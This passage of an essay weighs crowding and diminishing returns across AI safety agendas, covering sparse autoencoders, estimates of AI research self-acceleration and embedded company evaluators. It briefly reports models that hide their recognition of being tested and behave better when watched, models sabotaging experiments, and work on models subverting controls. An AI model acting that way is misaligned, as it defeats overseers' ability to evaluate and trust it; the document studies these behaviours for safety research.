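Concentration of power keeps its advantage over misuse in every row, but loses its advantage over research automation if even a thousandth of the related work counts. Nobody knows the right fraction to within a factor of ten. If returns diminish more slowly (η = 0.5), the figures in the first row rise to 42% and 12%.

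The logarithmic formula is also least reliable for very small fields. If returns are still rising at this size, the first 20 people working on concentration of power make the next 20 more useful rather than less.

The area with the fewest people may be neither research automation nor misuse, so neglectedness alone isn't enough to choose between them. Even so, Hadshar advises most people to keep concentration of power in mind while doing other work, because badly executed plans could backfire, but thinks working on it is probably the best option for the few who are well placed to do so. Some researchers wouldn't have to choose between these areas, because auditing a model for hidden goals could reveal either a secret loyalty to a chief executive or a goal that nobody intended.

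## When does extra work on one agenda lose value in a small field?

An agenda can be crowded even when the problem it addresses has too few people. If 100 people work on a problem and 80 of them share an agenda, the next person to join the 80 may add very little, although the same person could help a lot elsewhere. There are four main causes of crowding, and each has a different remedy:

- Duplicated projects: several people do the same work without knowing it. They could avoid this by telling each other their plans.
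- Exhaustion of the easiest questions: better communication doesn't help here, so newcomers have to take on harder questions or choose another agenda.
- Shortage of complements, such as mentors, computing power and data: a funder may do more good by paying for these than by paying another salary.
- Shared assumptions: if everyone relies on the same mistaken belief, they all fail together, however well they coordinate. Some people need to work on an approach that doesn't depend on it.

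### How often would people pick the same project?

Suppose an agenda has 50 equally good projects, and each researcher picks one at random without knowing what the others chose. The chance that a researcher doesn't pick a given project is 49/50, or 0.98, so after N researchers have chosen, the chance that the next one picks an untouched project is 0.98^N. This is 67% after 20 researchers, 13% after 100 and 2% after 200.

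Fifty researchers could cover all 50 projects, but if they choose this way they will cover only about 32. If they claimed projects on a public list, they would cover all 50. A 51st researcher would then have nothing new to do, whereas without the list that person would have a 36% chance of finding an untouched project. Coordination therefore lets the same staff cover more projects, but it also means the agenda runs out of new ones sooner.

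Most researchers prefer the project that looks best, so they pick the same project more often than they would by choosing at random. Reading the literature only partly helps, because it doesn't show work that others have just started.

Some duplication is useful as a check. Suppose a project answers a yes-or-no question, both answers are equally likely beforehand, and a careful team gets it right 80% of the time. If a second team works independently and agrees, the chance that they are right rises to 94%. If the two disagree, which happens about a third of the time, the first result is less certain than it seemed. A tenth attempt would rarely change anyone's mind. Even the second adds little if both teams used the same flawed data, since they would probably make the same mistake.

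### Duplication or harder ideas?

Economists often describe duplication with a single exponent, λ (lambda). If R is the number of researchers working at one time, their output grows as R^λ. With λ = 1, twice as many researchers produce twice as much. With λ = 0.5, doubling the staff raises output by only 41%, because the square root of 2 is about 1.41, and one extra researcher adds half as much as the average researcher produces. (This corresponds to η = 0.5 in the earlier formula for marginal returns, if R there means current staff.)

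No single λ fits the 50-project example. Going from 20 researchers to 40 raises the number of projects covered by 67%, but going from 100 to 200 raises it by 13%. An estimate of λ made while an agenda is small could therefore be much too optimistic once the agenda has grown.

A low λ doesn't prove that people are duplicating each other's work, either. Suppose output depends equally on researchers and computing power, and is proportional to the square root of their product. Doubling the researchers alone again gives 41% more output, but doubling both gives 100% more. In that case, a list of claimed projects wouldn't raise output, and the field should buy more computing power.

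*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) gives the best-known measurements of research productivity. It compares growth rates in several fields with the number of researchers, estimated by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers. The number of researchers needed to keep computer chip density doubling at a steady rate had grown more than 18-fold since the early 1970s. Across the US economy, research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while growth per unit of research had fallen by a factor of 41.

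This decline could come from duplication, from ideas becoming harder to find, or from both. A simple model separates them:

growth rate = a × R^λ × A^(−β)

A is existing knowledge, a is a constant, and β (beta) sets how much harder each advance makes the next one. If λ = 1, there is no duplication, and harder ideas explain the whole 18-fold rise in the number of researchers needed for chips. If λ = 0.5, duplication reduces that 18-fold rise to a 4.2-fold increase in effective research, and harder ideas explain the remaining factor of 4.2. Nobody knows λ well enough to say which value is closer to the truth.

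The difference between duplication and the exhaustion of easy questions matters when people are thinking of leaving an agenda. If half the staff leave, duplication falls immediately and those who stay become more productive. But the easy questions have still been answered, so only the harder ones are left for those who stay.

The results of Bloom and colleagues apply poorly to AI safety agendas that are only a few years old. Chip makers had worked on one well-defined goal for decades, whereas AI safety researchers study models that companies replace every few months, and new models can bring new easy questions. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published by Google DeepMind's interpretability team in December 2025, gives the example of models that behave differently when they recognise a test. Earlier models hardly did this, so researchers had little to study.

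### When everyone makes the same bet

Shared assumptions are harder to notice because each project can look sensible by itself. If ten teams each have an independent 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 97%. Now suppose that all ten rely on the same assumption, which has a 50% chance of being true, and that each team has a 60% chance of success if it is true and none if it is false. Each team still has a 30% chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds falls to about 50%, and adding another hundred teams would not raise it above 50%.

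The philosopher of science Philip Kitcher argued in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990) that scientists who all pick the most promising approach can do worse as a group than scientists who split up. For example, ten researchers might choose between approaches A and B, exactly one of which can work. The chance that A is the workable approach is 60%, and the chance that B is the workable approach is 40%. Each person on the workable approach has a 20% chance of solving the problem.

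The community succeeds 54% of the time if all ten choose A. The best possible split is six on A and four on B, which raises the success rate to 68%, even though all ten could agree that A is the better bet.

Kitcher suggested that ambition could help researchers divide their effort well. If one person gets all the credit for a solution, each of ten people working on A has about a 5% chance of getting it, while someone who switched to B would have an 8% chance. People keep switching until seven are on A and three are on B, and the community succeeds 67% of the time, almost as often as with the best split. Michael Strevens (2003) argued that this is a benefit of the scientific custom of giving nearly all the credit to whoever makes a discovery first.

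This mechanism is probably weaker in AI safety. Researchers need a job or a grant long before anyone can tell whether they have solved the problem, and much of the money comes from one foundation. If mentors and funders prefer A, a newcomer may do better by joining A even when it is crowded. Kitcher's calculation also assumes that everyone knows the odds of success, which nobody does for an AI safety agenda.

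Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon (2009) dropped that requirement. They simulated scientists exploring a landscape in which each location was a research approach and its height was the importance of the findings there. "Followers" moved towards approaches that had worked for others, while "mavericks" avoided those others had already tried. Mavericks found far more than followers, and adding some mavericks to a population of followers helped.

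This result has not held up well. Jason Alexander, Johannes Himmelreich and Christopher Thompson (2015) identified errors behind it and showed that deliberately seeking novelty isn't always the best strategy. Johanna Thoma (2015) rebuilt the model and did find a benefit from mixing the two types, but only if scientists knew enough about distant work and could move to it. This condition matters in AI safety, where someone with several years of experience in one method may find it hard to switch.

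Kevin Zollman (2010) studied a different danger, giving up on a good method too early. In his model, scientists test whichever of two methods currently looks better and share their results. A run of bad luck can make the better method look worse. If everyone hears about it, they all abandon the method, and nobody collects the data that would correct the mistake. In the model, communities that shared less information took longer to agree but were right more often. Zollman's historical example was the theory that bacteria cause stomach ulcers, which doctors largely dropped after a big study in 1954 failed to find the bacteria. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the 1980s and later won a Nobel Prize.

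Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor (2017) found that Zollman's effect appears only when there are few scientists, each experiment gives little data and the two methods are nearly equal. In a large field with good experiments, sharing everything works fine. The first two conditions describe many AI safety agendas quite well, so this finding weakens Zollman's argument less for AI safety than for science in general. Keeping results secret for the sake of diversity would still be a mistake, because a funder can get the same benefit by paying a few people to continue an approach that others have left.

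### Could more people make each person more useful?

The opposing view is that young agendas have increasing returns, which means λ is above 1. With λ = 1.2, for example, doubling the staff would multiply output by 2.3.

One reason is that people can share tools. If software takes five researcher-years to build and saves each user a tenth of their working time, 50 users will save as much time as it took to build within a year. Ten users will need five years, and by then the models it was built for may be obsolete.

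Early researchers also train their successors. Someone who recruits two capable people who would otherwise have done unrelated work may contribute more that way than through their own papers. A group needs a certain size before its members can review each other's work properly. Five people form ten pairs and 20 form 190, so even if most pairs have little to discuss, each person in the larger group is more likely to have the few colleagues they need who understand the details of their work.

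Size can help with governments and companies too. Officials are unlikely to require a test that only one team has tried. Anthropic gave METR access to its internal data, but it probably would not have done the same for a new three-person group.

These benefits tend to level off. A second toolkit is less useful than the first, and a mentor with ten students has less time for each of them. Many of the benefits also extend to the wider field. A person who learns to run careful experiments on one agenda can take that skill to another, so these benefits are a stronger reason to grow AI safety as a whole than to grow whichever agenda is popular. Credibility can do harm if it attracts people to an approach before anyone has tested it.

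The return from each additional person could easily rise until an agenda has 20 people and fall after it has 50. The turning point depends on the agenda, so a real case is more informative than the general argument.

### The bet on sparse autoencoders

One real case comes from interpretability research. As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers had hoped that each neuron, a small unit that produces one of these numbers, would stand for one concept, but many seemed to respond to unrelated things. In one image model, for example, a neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores them in overlapping combinations.

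A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network meant to undo the overlap. It rewrites each list of activations as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary, and researchers hope that each item, called a latent, matches a single concept. If this worked well enough, they might be able to look up whether a model was planning to deceive someone.

Arb Research's 2025 review lists 44 papers and posts on this approach, more than for any other interpretability agenda, and estimates that 50 to 100 full-time equivalents (FTEs) worked on it. It describes the funders as "everyone, roughly". The headcount is about 8 to 16% of the 620 technical FTEs that McAleese counted that year, although the two estimates used different methods.

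Daniel Tan describes how he joined what he calls the "SAE bandwagon". Hearing about a promising result that used SAEs convinced him that such approaches would finally explain language models from end to end. He built a tool at a hackathon, then worked on extending the method in a mentoring programme. Doing the research made him more pessimistic, partly because people in the field could not agree on what a "feature" was or how to extract one.

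### What Google DeepMind tested

In work published in 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAEs were useful for the practical task of detecting harmful user requests, including those that came with a jailbreak. They compared SAEs with a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns from labelled examples how much weight to give each number in the activations.

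The team used Gemma 2, one of Google's open-weight models, with 4,046 training examples. It tested the classifiers on 3,850 examples from different datasets, including jailbreaks absent from the training data. Some prompts combined dangerous text with a harmless task, such as listing synonyms, so a classifier could not succeed just by detecting alarming words.

The researchers expected SAEs to do better on these unfamiliar prompts. A probe that uses only a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in its training data than one that uses every number.

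They found the opposite. The linear probe scored above 0.999 on a scale where 1 is perfect, even on the new prompts. A classifier based on a single SAE latent could not fit the training data. One using about 20 latents did well on familiar kinds of prompts but noticeably worse on new ones. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap. The SAEs also seemed to discard useful information. When the team trained a linear probe on an SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations, its score fell by about 0.002 on familiar prompts and 0.048 on new ones.

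SAEs did help in one way, by revealing that only the harmless examples contained questions, so a classifier could have told the two classes apart by question marks alone. The team fixed the data before comparing the methods, which also helped the linear probe and probably made the SAEs look worse relative to it.

Smith and colleagues said that this result alone would not have made them change direction, but others had found similar problems. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) compared SAEs with simple methods on many datasets and found that SAEs rarely did better. Even for finding flaws in data, simpler methods could do about as well. Other teams had disappointing results when they used SAEs to steer models or remove knowledge from them, and Apollo Research found that linear probes beat SAEs at detecting deceptive behaviour. However, one Anthropic study reported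 a slight advantage for SAEs in detecting misuse related to biology.

This kind of duplication is useful, since several studies of much the same question persuaded people when one would not have. But the studies were less independent than they look, because Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda co-wrote both the Google DeepMind work and the paper by Kantamneni and colleagues.

Google DeepMind's team then moved most of its effort to other projects. It thought the field had probably put too much work into SAEs, but it expected them to remain useful for some purposes and did not want everyone to stop. Nanda, who leads the team, said in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, that SAEs are good at suggesting explanations nobody had thought of, but that simpler methods work better when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change.

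Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 illustrate the second case. The model appeared never to misbehave, because it often recognised that it was being tested. Researchers compared its activations on a prompt about a test with those on a prompt about a real user, then subtracted the difference while the model ran. The measured rate of misbehaviour rose from 0% to about 8%. According to Google DeepMind, sparse autoencoders did not beat this method, which needed only one pair of prompts.

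### What has happened since

Work on SAEs continued with a June project on a new version of them, included in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), which described them as a valuable tool. In May, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) had introduced a method that, like SAEs, is trained to reconstruct activations, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One model turns activations into a written description, and another tries to rebuild the activations from the description alone. A better reconstruction requires a description that contains more information, but the training doesn't directly require the description to be accurate.

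Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) says that sparse autoencoders and related tools have taught the company a great deal, but that people still have to interpret their complicated outputs. The paper's new method produces text that anyone can read. During checks on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, it revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. In a separate benchmark, AI agents that used the method were better than agents using other methods at investigating a model that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave.

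Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, makes a more radical challenge in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that the field misread the evidence for superposition. The last layer of InceptionV1, an early image model, had seemed tangled, with almost no neurons that people could easily understand. Cammarata attributes this to flaws in the model's architecture and to weak tools. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with no change in size or training data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret.

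Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) extend the claim to language models in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They find that these models' neurons are active only part of the time, that short descriptions can explain them, and that people can predict when they will fire. If this holds across many models, researchers could study the original network directly, and much of the work on SAEs was an attempt to separate concepts that weren't mixed together. Cammarata calls the idea a working hypothesis, and the company that proposed it also did the follow-up study, so other groups still need to check it.

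Anthropic's interpretability team also used to focus mainly on breaking models down into understandable components, but now concentrates on work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Lindsey's reasons include recent misbehaviour by AI systems and the growing amount of reasoning that models do without writing it down. These reasons concern the urgency of other work, so the change is only weak evidence that the older agenda had run out of good projects.

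### Was it crowding or a weak method?

The linear probe would have outperformed the SAE whether ten people or a hundred were working on SAEs, because the SAE discarded information about harmful intent. The results were disappointing mainly because the method was weaker than people had hoped, at least for detecting and changing known concepts.

Some of the 44 papers and posts overlapped, but there is little sign of wasteful duplication. Judging by their titles, about nine proposed a new version of SAEs or a replacement for them, six dealt with images or video, and three with removing knowledge from models. Others looked for basic flaws, including one showing that SAEs trained on the same data learn different features.

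The explanation that the agenda had run out of easy improvements doesn't fit well either. Smith and colleagues thought that Matryoshka SAEs, a fairly small change to the training method, had made substantial progress on known problems.

Shared assumptions explain much better why extra work loses value. For a long time researchers judged SAEs by how accurately they reconstructed activations with few latents, and kept improving that score without knowing whether it made SAEs more useful. Nanda says he learned little in the first half of 2024, when his team worked this way. The team learned much more once it started testing SAEs on practical tasks. A few people could have compared an SAE with a linear probe much earlier, since a probe is easy to train and takes little compute.

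The literature may also have been too encouraging. While writing *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni and colleagues found surprisingly few published cases in which SAEs had failed to help with a practical task. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, they say they repeatedly believed promising SAE results that disappeared when they looked harder for a good alternative. They had hoped SAEs would do better, and other researchers with the same hope who stopped after the first comparison would have published a success.

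Having so many people on the agenda didn't cause the mistake, but it meant more effort was lost to it. With λ = 0.5, half as many SAE researchers would have produced about 71% as much, leaving 25 to 50 people to work on methods that didn't depend on the same assumptions. Some of them might have returned to neurons, or tested simple probes, a year or two sooner.

This case also gives some support to the increasing-returns argument. Google DeepMind released a large set of trained SAEs called Gemma Scope, which saved other groups the considerable cost of training their own, and researchers made an early test of removing knowledge part of a shared benchmark. People also used their skills in later work. Subhash Kantamneni, who helped show that SAEs were worse than simple probes, was a lead author of Anthropic's work on natural language autoencoders a year later. These gains make the investment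 in SAEs less wasteful than the test results suggest, but the same people could have learned most of those skills on a more varied set of projects.

Everyone leaving SAE research would be an overreaction. Smith and colleagues found it extremely hard to tell which of the method's flaws were fundamental and which could be fixed, and this is the situation in which, according to Zollman's model, researchers should not all give up together. Smith's team suggested that the people who stay should study why SAEs fail at practical tasks and spend much less time improving reconstruction scores.

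## Had work on automated AI research reached diminishing returns by late 2026?

By late 2026, one part of the work had reached diminishing returns. Researchers had learned most of what they could from modelling an intelligence explosion with public data, and another such forecast would probably have added little. But experiments and measurements inside AI companies had barely begun, so an extra person could still do a lot there if a company gave them access.

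### What r measures

The main open question is whether AI research done by AI would keep speeding up or gradually slow down. The answer depends on r, the returns to research effort. If doubling research effort doubles the quality of AI software, r is 1, and if it quadruples the quality, r is 2.

The formula used earlier for research productivity shows why r matters:

growth rate = a × R^λ × A^(−β)

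Here A is the quality of AI software, for example how little computing power it needs to reach a given score. Once AI does all the research, the number of researchers R depends on A, because software that runs twice as efficiently lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Replacing R with a multiple of A gives

growth rate = constant × A^(λ − β)

Progress therefore speeds up as software improves if λ is larger than β (r > 1, since r = λ/β), and slows down if λ is smaller than β (r < 1).

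In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. Their central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9. Chan and colleagues average the underlying figures to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second takes 3.4 months, and progress is ten times as fast after about 17 months. The projection of a tenfold speed-up within a year and a half comes from this calculation.

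The timing depends on the sizes of λ and β as well as on r. If both were half as large, r would be the same, but the tenfold speed-up would take about 32 months.

None of this shows whether AI safety needs more people. The parameter r describes how much AI research improves AI, whereas the η used earlier describes how quickly extra work on a problem loses value. A high r makes automated research a more important problem, but it doesn't make the next safety researcher more productive.

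### How good are the estimates?

The estimates are imprecise. The 90% range for language models is entirely above 1, at 1.07 to 3.21, but the other two ranges, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, both include values above and below 1.

The data are also limited. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting published papers in each area, which misses ideas from outside it. Modern language models, for example, use residual connections, a design heavily inspired by work in computer vision. Ho and Whitfill also had only an average growth rate for software progress. They tried a second method, based on OpenAI's staff numbers and spending on computing power since 2022. Their figures for it imply an r of about 0.96, just below the threshold of 1.

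Limited computing power could lower r much further, because researchers need chips to run experiments and a company can't copy chips the way it can copy an AI researcher. Ho and Whitfill estimate that computing power accounts for about two-thirds of the research input. In a standard economic model with a fixed supply of chips, r falls by two-thirds, which lowers the central estimates to roughly 0.4 to 0.6.

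The severity of the compute bottleneck depends on how well extra researchers can substitute for chips. Economists describe this with a parameter ρ, which is more negative when substitution is harder. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* calculates that with ρ = −0.2, even an unlimited supply of AI researchers would speed up software progress only about 30-fold. If both inputs have equal weight, ρ = −0.5 would lower that limit to fourfold. Forethought quotes Epoch AI as saying it knows of no good estimate of ρ.

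In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) fitted two models to data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. The result depends on whether experiments need more computing power as the largest training runs grow. If they do, the limited data suggest that software improvements alone couldn't cause an intelligence explosion. Chan and colleagues think it is unclear whether experiments need this extra computing power. Small experiments may reveal little about what works in very large models, but researchers can already extrapolate from some very small experiments.

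There is no direct evidence about slow processes. Training runs can take three months or more, and nobody outside the companies knows how far they could avoid this delay by repeatedly improving an existing model. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, works out what such a delay would do in theory. If an improvement takes six months to produce a better AI researcher, and each cycle multiplies the effect of a small improvement by 1.5, that effect would take at least ten months to double, however many AI researchers the company ran.

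### Which questions could more researchers settle?

| Open question | What more outside researchers could do | What they would still need |
|---|---|---|
| What is r? | Find better measures of software quality and research effort | How companies divide spending between staff, experiments and running AI researchers |
| Would computing power hold progress back? | Run small experiments | Trials inside companies and tests at the scale of the largest models |
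| Which research tasks resist automation? | Test AI on choosing ideas and debugging | Records of where company staff have to step in |
| Would long training runs hold progress back? | Model the effect of delays | Companies' schedules, and how much they gain without retraining |

Some of the missing evidence would be cheap to collect. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice as many researchers, twice as much computing power, or twice as much of both. Managers might guess badly, but there are hardly any answers to compare. A better test would randomly assign teams different amounts of labour and computing power. This is expensive, though using AI labour instead of human labour would reduce the cost.

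Testing whether an idea that works in small models also works in the largest ones requires a training run at the largest scale. Very few organisations can afford one, so more staff wouldn't be enough. One reader of Ho and Whitfill's article doubted that their experiments would produce much that ordinary machine learning research didn't already cover, and preferred to study what stops AI from doing real research tasks. This research would also be easier for outsiders, at least until they need to know how the tasks look inside a company.

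### Were new papers repeating old ones?

Many papers on automated AI research covered the same ground. In March 2025, Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argued that feedback loops could overcome diminishing returns to AI R&D. Two months later, Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* took up the same debate in Epoch AI's newsletter. In September 2026, Burtsev published a condition for AI progress to sustain itself, and so did Cunningham's team. Burtsev describes the two conditions as closely related and independently derived.

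Independent agreement is less useful for a derivation than for an experiment, because two models with similar assumptions should give similar answers.

The later papers still add new results. Cunningham and colleagues separate the abilities that help with AI research from those that matter to the wider economy, and show that the first could accelerate without the second. They also describe temporary spurts, in which AI can improve only one of two pieces of software needed to train a model, so progress speeds up until the other limits it. Burtsev shows that AI companies could form a self-amplifying system by learning from each other, even if none of them would be self-amplifying alone, which matters for anyone trying to regulate companies one by one. But these results come from theoretical models, and nobody has measured the quantities that would show whether they apply.

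Several of these works also share authors, so counting them overstates how independent the literature is. Parker Whitfill co-wrote the article with Ho, the paper with Wu and the paper by Cunningham and colleagues. Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, who wrote Forethought's March 2025 essay, also co-wrote the September 2026 paper by Chan and colleagues.

The best evidence of diminishing returns comes from people who did the work. Ho and Whitfill thought in 2025 that theory, conceptual arguments and statistics had yielded much of their value "given existing data", though they also noted that few people had thought about the subject rigorously. Even a small research agenda can apparently run short of good projects if everyone working on it needs the same missing data.

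Cunningham and colleagues measure AI capabilities on an index that Epoch AI builds from benchmark scores. In their model, progress sustains itself if a one-point rise in the index makes AI R&D at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the actual gain per point has been 9% since coding agents appeared, though they think it has been rising.

The 15% threshold is based on the assumption that the efficiency of AI software triples every year, but other cited estimates go as high as tenfold. At tenfold, with everything else unchanged, the threshold would drop to about 7%, below the 9% estimate, which could reverse the conclusion. Better figures for the computing power used to train models since 2024 would help more than another derivation.

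### How quickly did the benchmarks wear out?

Benchmarks of research ability overlap too, since most of them test engineering. According to company reports summarised by Cunningham and colleagues, by 2026 models generally beat people who had 8 to 40 hours to work on optimisation problems. Debugging was harder, and Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 still failed some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced staff could complete in hours or days.

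METR tracks the length of tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take a human expert. That length has doubled about every three months since 2024. At this rate, a benchmark whose longest tasks are eight times as long as those models can complete now will be useful for about nine months. Designing the tasks and paying experts to attempt them could take nearly as long.

Building another engineering benchmark is therefore a poor use of time. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues) recommends more tests of whether AI can choose good research ideas and whether it is as good at safety research as at capabilities research. Tests of safety research would show whether automation was helping safety teams keep up, which none of the estimates of r can show.

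### Did the results change any decisions?

Work on automated AI research changed at least one company's published reasoning. In February 2026, Anthropic argued in a risk report that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed a very low risk of catastrophe from automating R&D. METR (2026) reviewed the report and found that it did not adequately support this claim. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and had counted one missing answer as negative. It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before automating all of it.

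METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report but agreed with its conclusion, because later tests and experience suggested that the model couldn't automate R&D in key fields. The review improved the argument but didn't give Anthropic a reason to withhold the model.

Other decisions are harder to trace to research. Anthropic's 14-day wait before using new frontier models for capabilities research addresses the danger that this agenda describes, but no particular study seems to have prompted it. In September 2026, leaders of frontier AI companies called for pacing AI development, with outside evaluators working inside the companies as a first step, according to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Researchers had argued for better access for years, but the Hugging Face break-in that summer probably also helped prompt the call. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators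 are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that testing a finished model shortly before release could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development.

If people were persuaded mostly by incidents, past papers deserve less credit, and it is more valuable to have practical proposals ready for the next incident.

### Who could collect the missing data?

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* lists 14 measures. The two that outsiders could most easily estimate from public sources are how many researchers a company has and how it divides its computing power. Outsiders could also test released models and design surveys for companies to use.

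Companies could collect most of the remaining data. Some would take little work to collect, such as the share of R&D spending that goes to computing power, or a list of actions that AI systems may take without human approval. Tracking researchers' time would require new software and some way to protect staff privacy. Checking how many faults in AI-written work got past human reviewers would be harder, because companies would have to label which parts AI had written and agree on what counts as a fault.

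Some of these figures are too sensitive to publish. A company might not want competitors to know how much it relies on AI to allocate computing power, or customers to know how often its models tried to sabotage experiments. Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest that governments collect such data in confidence and perhaps publish industry-wide totals. Existing reporting rules do not supply this data.

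Outsiders must therefore rely on some of the less informative measures. For example, a falling number of researchers could be a sign of automation, but the number might rise first, because AI makes each human researcher more valuable until it can do the whole job. The share of R&D budgets spent on running AI researchers would be more informative, but Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on it. OpenAI had reported only that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding by AI grew 100-fold in six months, without giving the share itself.

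### Putting assessors inside the companies

Access improved a good deal during 2026. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models and see the models' raw reasoning. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which reviews Anthropic's risk report, lists non-public material that METR saw, including a draft internal review, five redacted passages from an earlier report, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

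In October, Anthropic went further and gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI followed in November, announcing agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert controls on themselves or their successors. Apollo can publicly explain the limits on its work, so readers can learn what it was unable to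 check. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal alignment tests.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the pilot falls short of what Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged in September. After Anthropic made a similar promise, Altman said evaluators would get the same level of access as employees. Mowshowitz hopes the pilot is a step towards that level of access.

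How much one more person can contribute depends on what data they can access. An outside forecaster mostly reworks the same public estimates as everyone else, while someone inside a company who could publish its spending on AI researchers would improve every existing model of an intelligence explosion. A year of that person's time could easily be more useful than several more years of outside forecasting.

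But companies decide how many assessors to admit, so training more of them helps only if there are places to fill. Someone who takes one of METR's six places may also displace another capable person. And the findings may not reach anyone else, as when Anthropic redacted parts of METR's October assessment.

The OpenAI pilots also cover only some of the open questions. Apollo and Transluce are looking for deception and sabotage, which matters for supervising automated researchers, but neither project is meant to measure r or test whether computing power limits progress. A lawyer or policy specialist who got companies to release the figures needed to answer those two questions might do more for this agenda than another economist. Even a modest release helps. For example, OpenAI later published data that anyone can analyse on how its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text,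 had changed over time.

### Did this work displace other work?

There is little evidence that work on automated AI research had reached diminishing returns by late 2026. Todd's worry in 2024 that the field was too focused on misalignment came before most of this research. The group working directly on research automation was also small. If it grew from 50 to 100 people in a year, it added 50, while the whole field, growing 20% a year from about 1,100 people, added about 220.

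Those 50 people could still have done something else. Other work probably lost the most when people with rare skills, such as the few economists who can model AI progress, chose this topic, and lost less when newcomers joined because it interested them. The attention the topic drew may have been a bigger loss to other work than the staff. Most of the researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed were already worried about automated research, and a major machine learning conference held a workshop on recursive self-improvement in 2026, so the topic no longer needs many people to argue that it deserves attention.

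### Do results expire fast enough to renew the need?

People who want to keep expanding this work can reply that its results go out of date unusually fast. METR judged that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk from automated R&D, but that judgement applied only to that model and weaker ones. AI's share of Anthropic's R&D work rose so quickly during 2026 that an assessment from the spring was unreliable by the autumn. Cunningham and colleagues' estimate of 9% will also go out of date if the gains from new models keep growing.

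This is a good argument for repeating measurements but a weak one for more theory, because the condition r > 1 still applies after a company releases a new model. Repeating a measurement also doesn't always take more people. Once a company has software that records how its researchers spend their time, the next report should take much less work than the first. Extra staff are most needed where each new generation of models calls for a different test, as when models learn to recognise the old one or start doing work that nobody had thought to measure.

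## How do future effort and the order of events change the comparison?

A headcount from 2025 or 2026 leaves out everyone who will start working on a problem later. A problem with few people today may have thousands in three years, and if so, one more person now matters less than the headcount implies. The better measure is the total effort a problem will receive before its deadline, the date after which a solution comes too late.

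*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) applies logarithmic returns to the total work people will have done on a problem by the deadline. If that total is x, the chance that one more unit of work solves the problem is proportional to 1/x.

Suppose two problems are equally important and tractable, and 100 people now work on each, contributing a year of work apiece. By their deadlines, the first problem will have attracted 2,000 such people and the second 200. The next person would do ten times as much good on the second problem (about three times as much if η = 0.5), even though the two headcounts are equal today.

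Nobody knows how many people will work on each problem in the future, and using an average can be misleading. Suppose the second problem will have 200 people, while the first is equally likely to have 2,000 or 200. The first problem's average is 1,100, which seems to make the second 5.5 times as good a choice. But Cotton-Barratt points out that we should average 1/x, where x is the number of people, and this reduces the advantage to 1.8 times. An extra person matters much more if few others join, so expecting others to work on a problem is a weak reason to avoid it unless they are nearly certain to do so.

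The calculation also assumes that one person's work doesn't affect how many others join. Cotton-Barratt also considers the opposite extreme, in which 1% more effort today leads to 1% more at every later date. In that case only past effort matters, and the two problems are equal again. The truth is probably somewhere in between. The first usable test for sabotage by AI researchers might attract many people to the topic, but a tenth forecast of an intelligence explosion probably wouldn't.

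### Early work and late work

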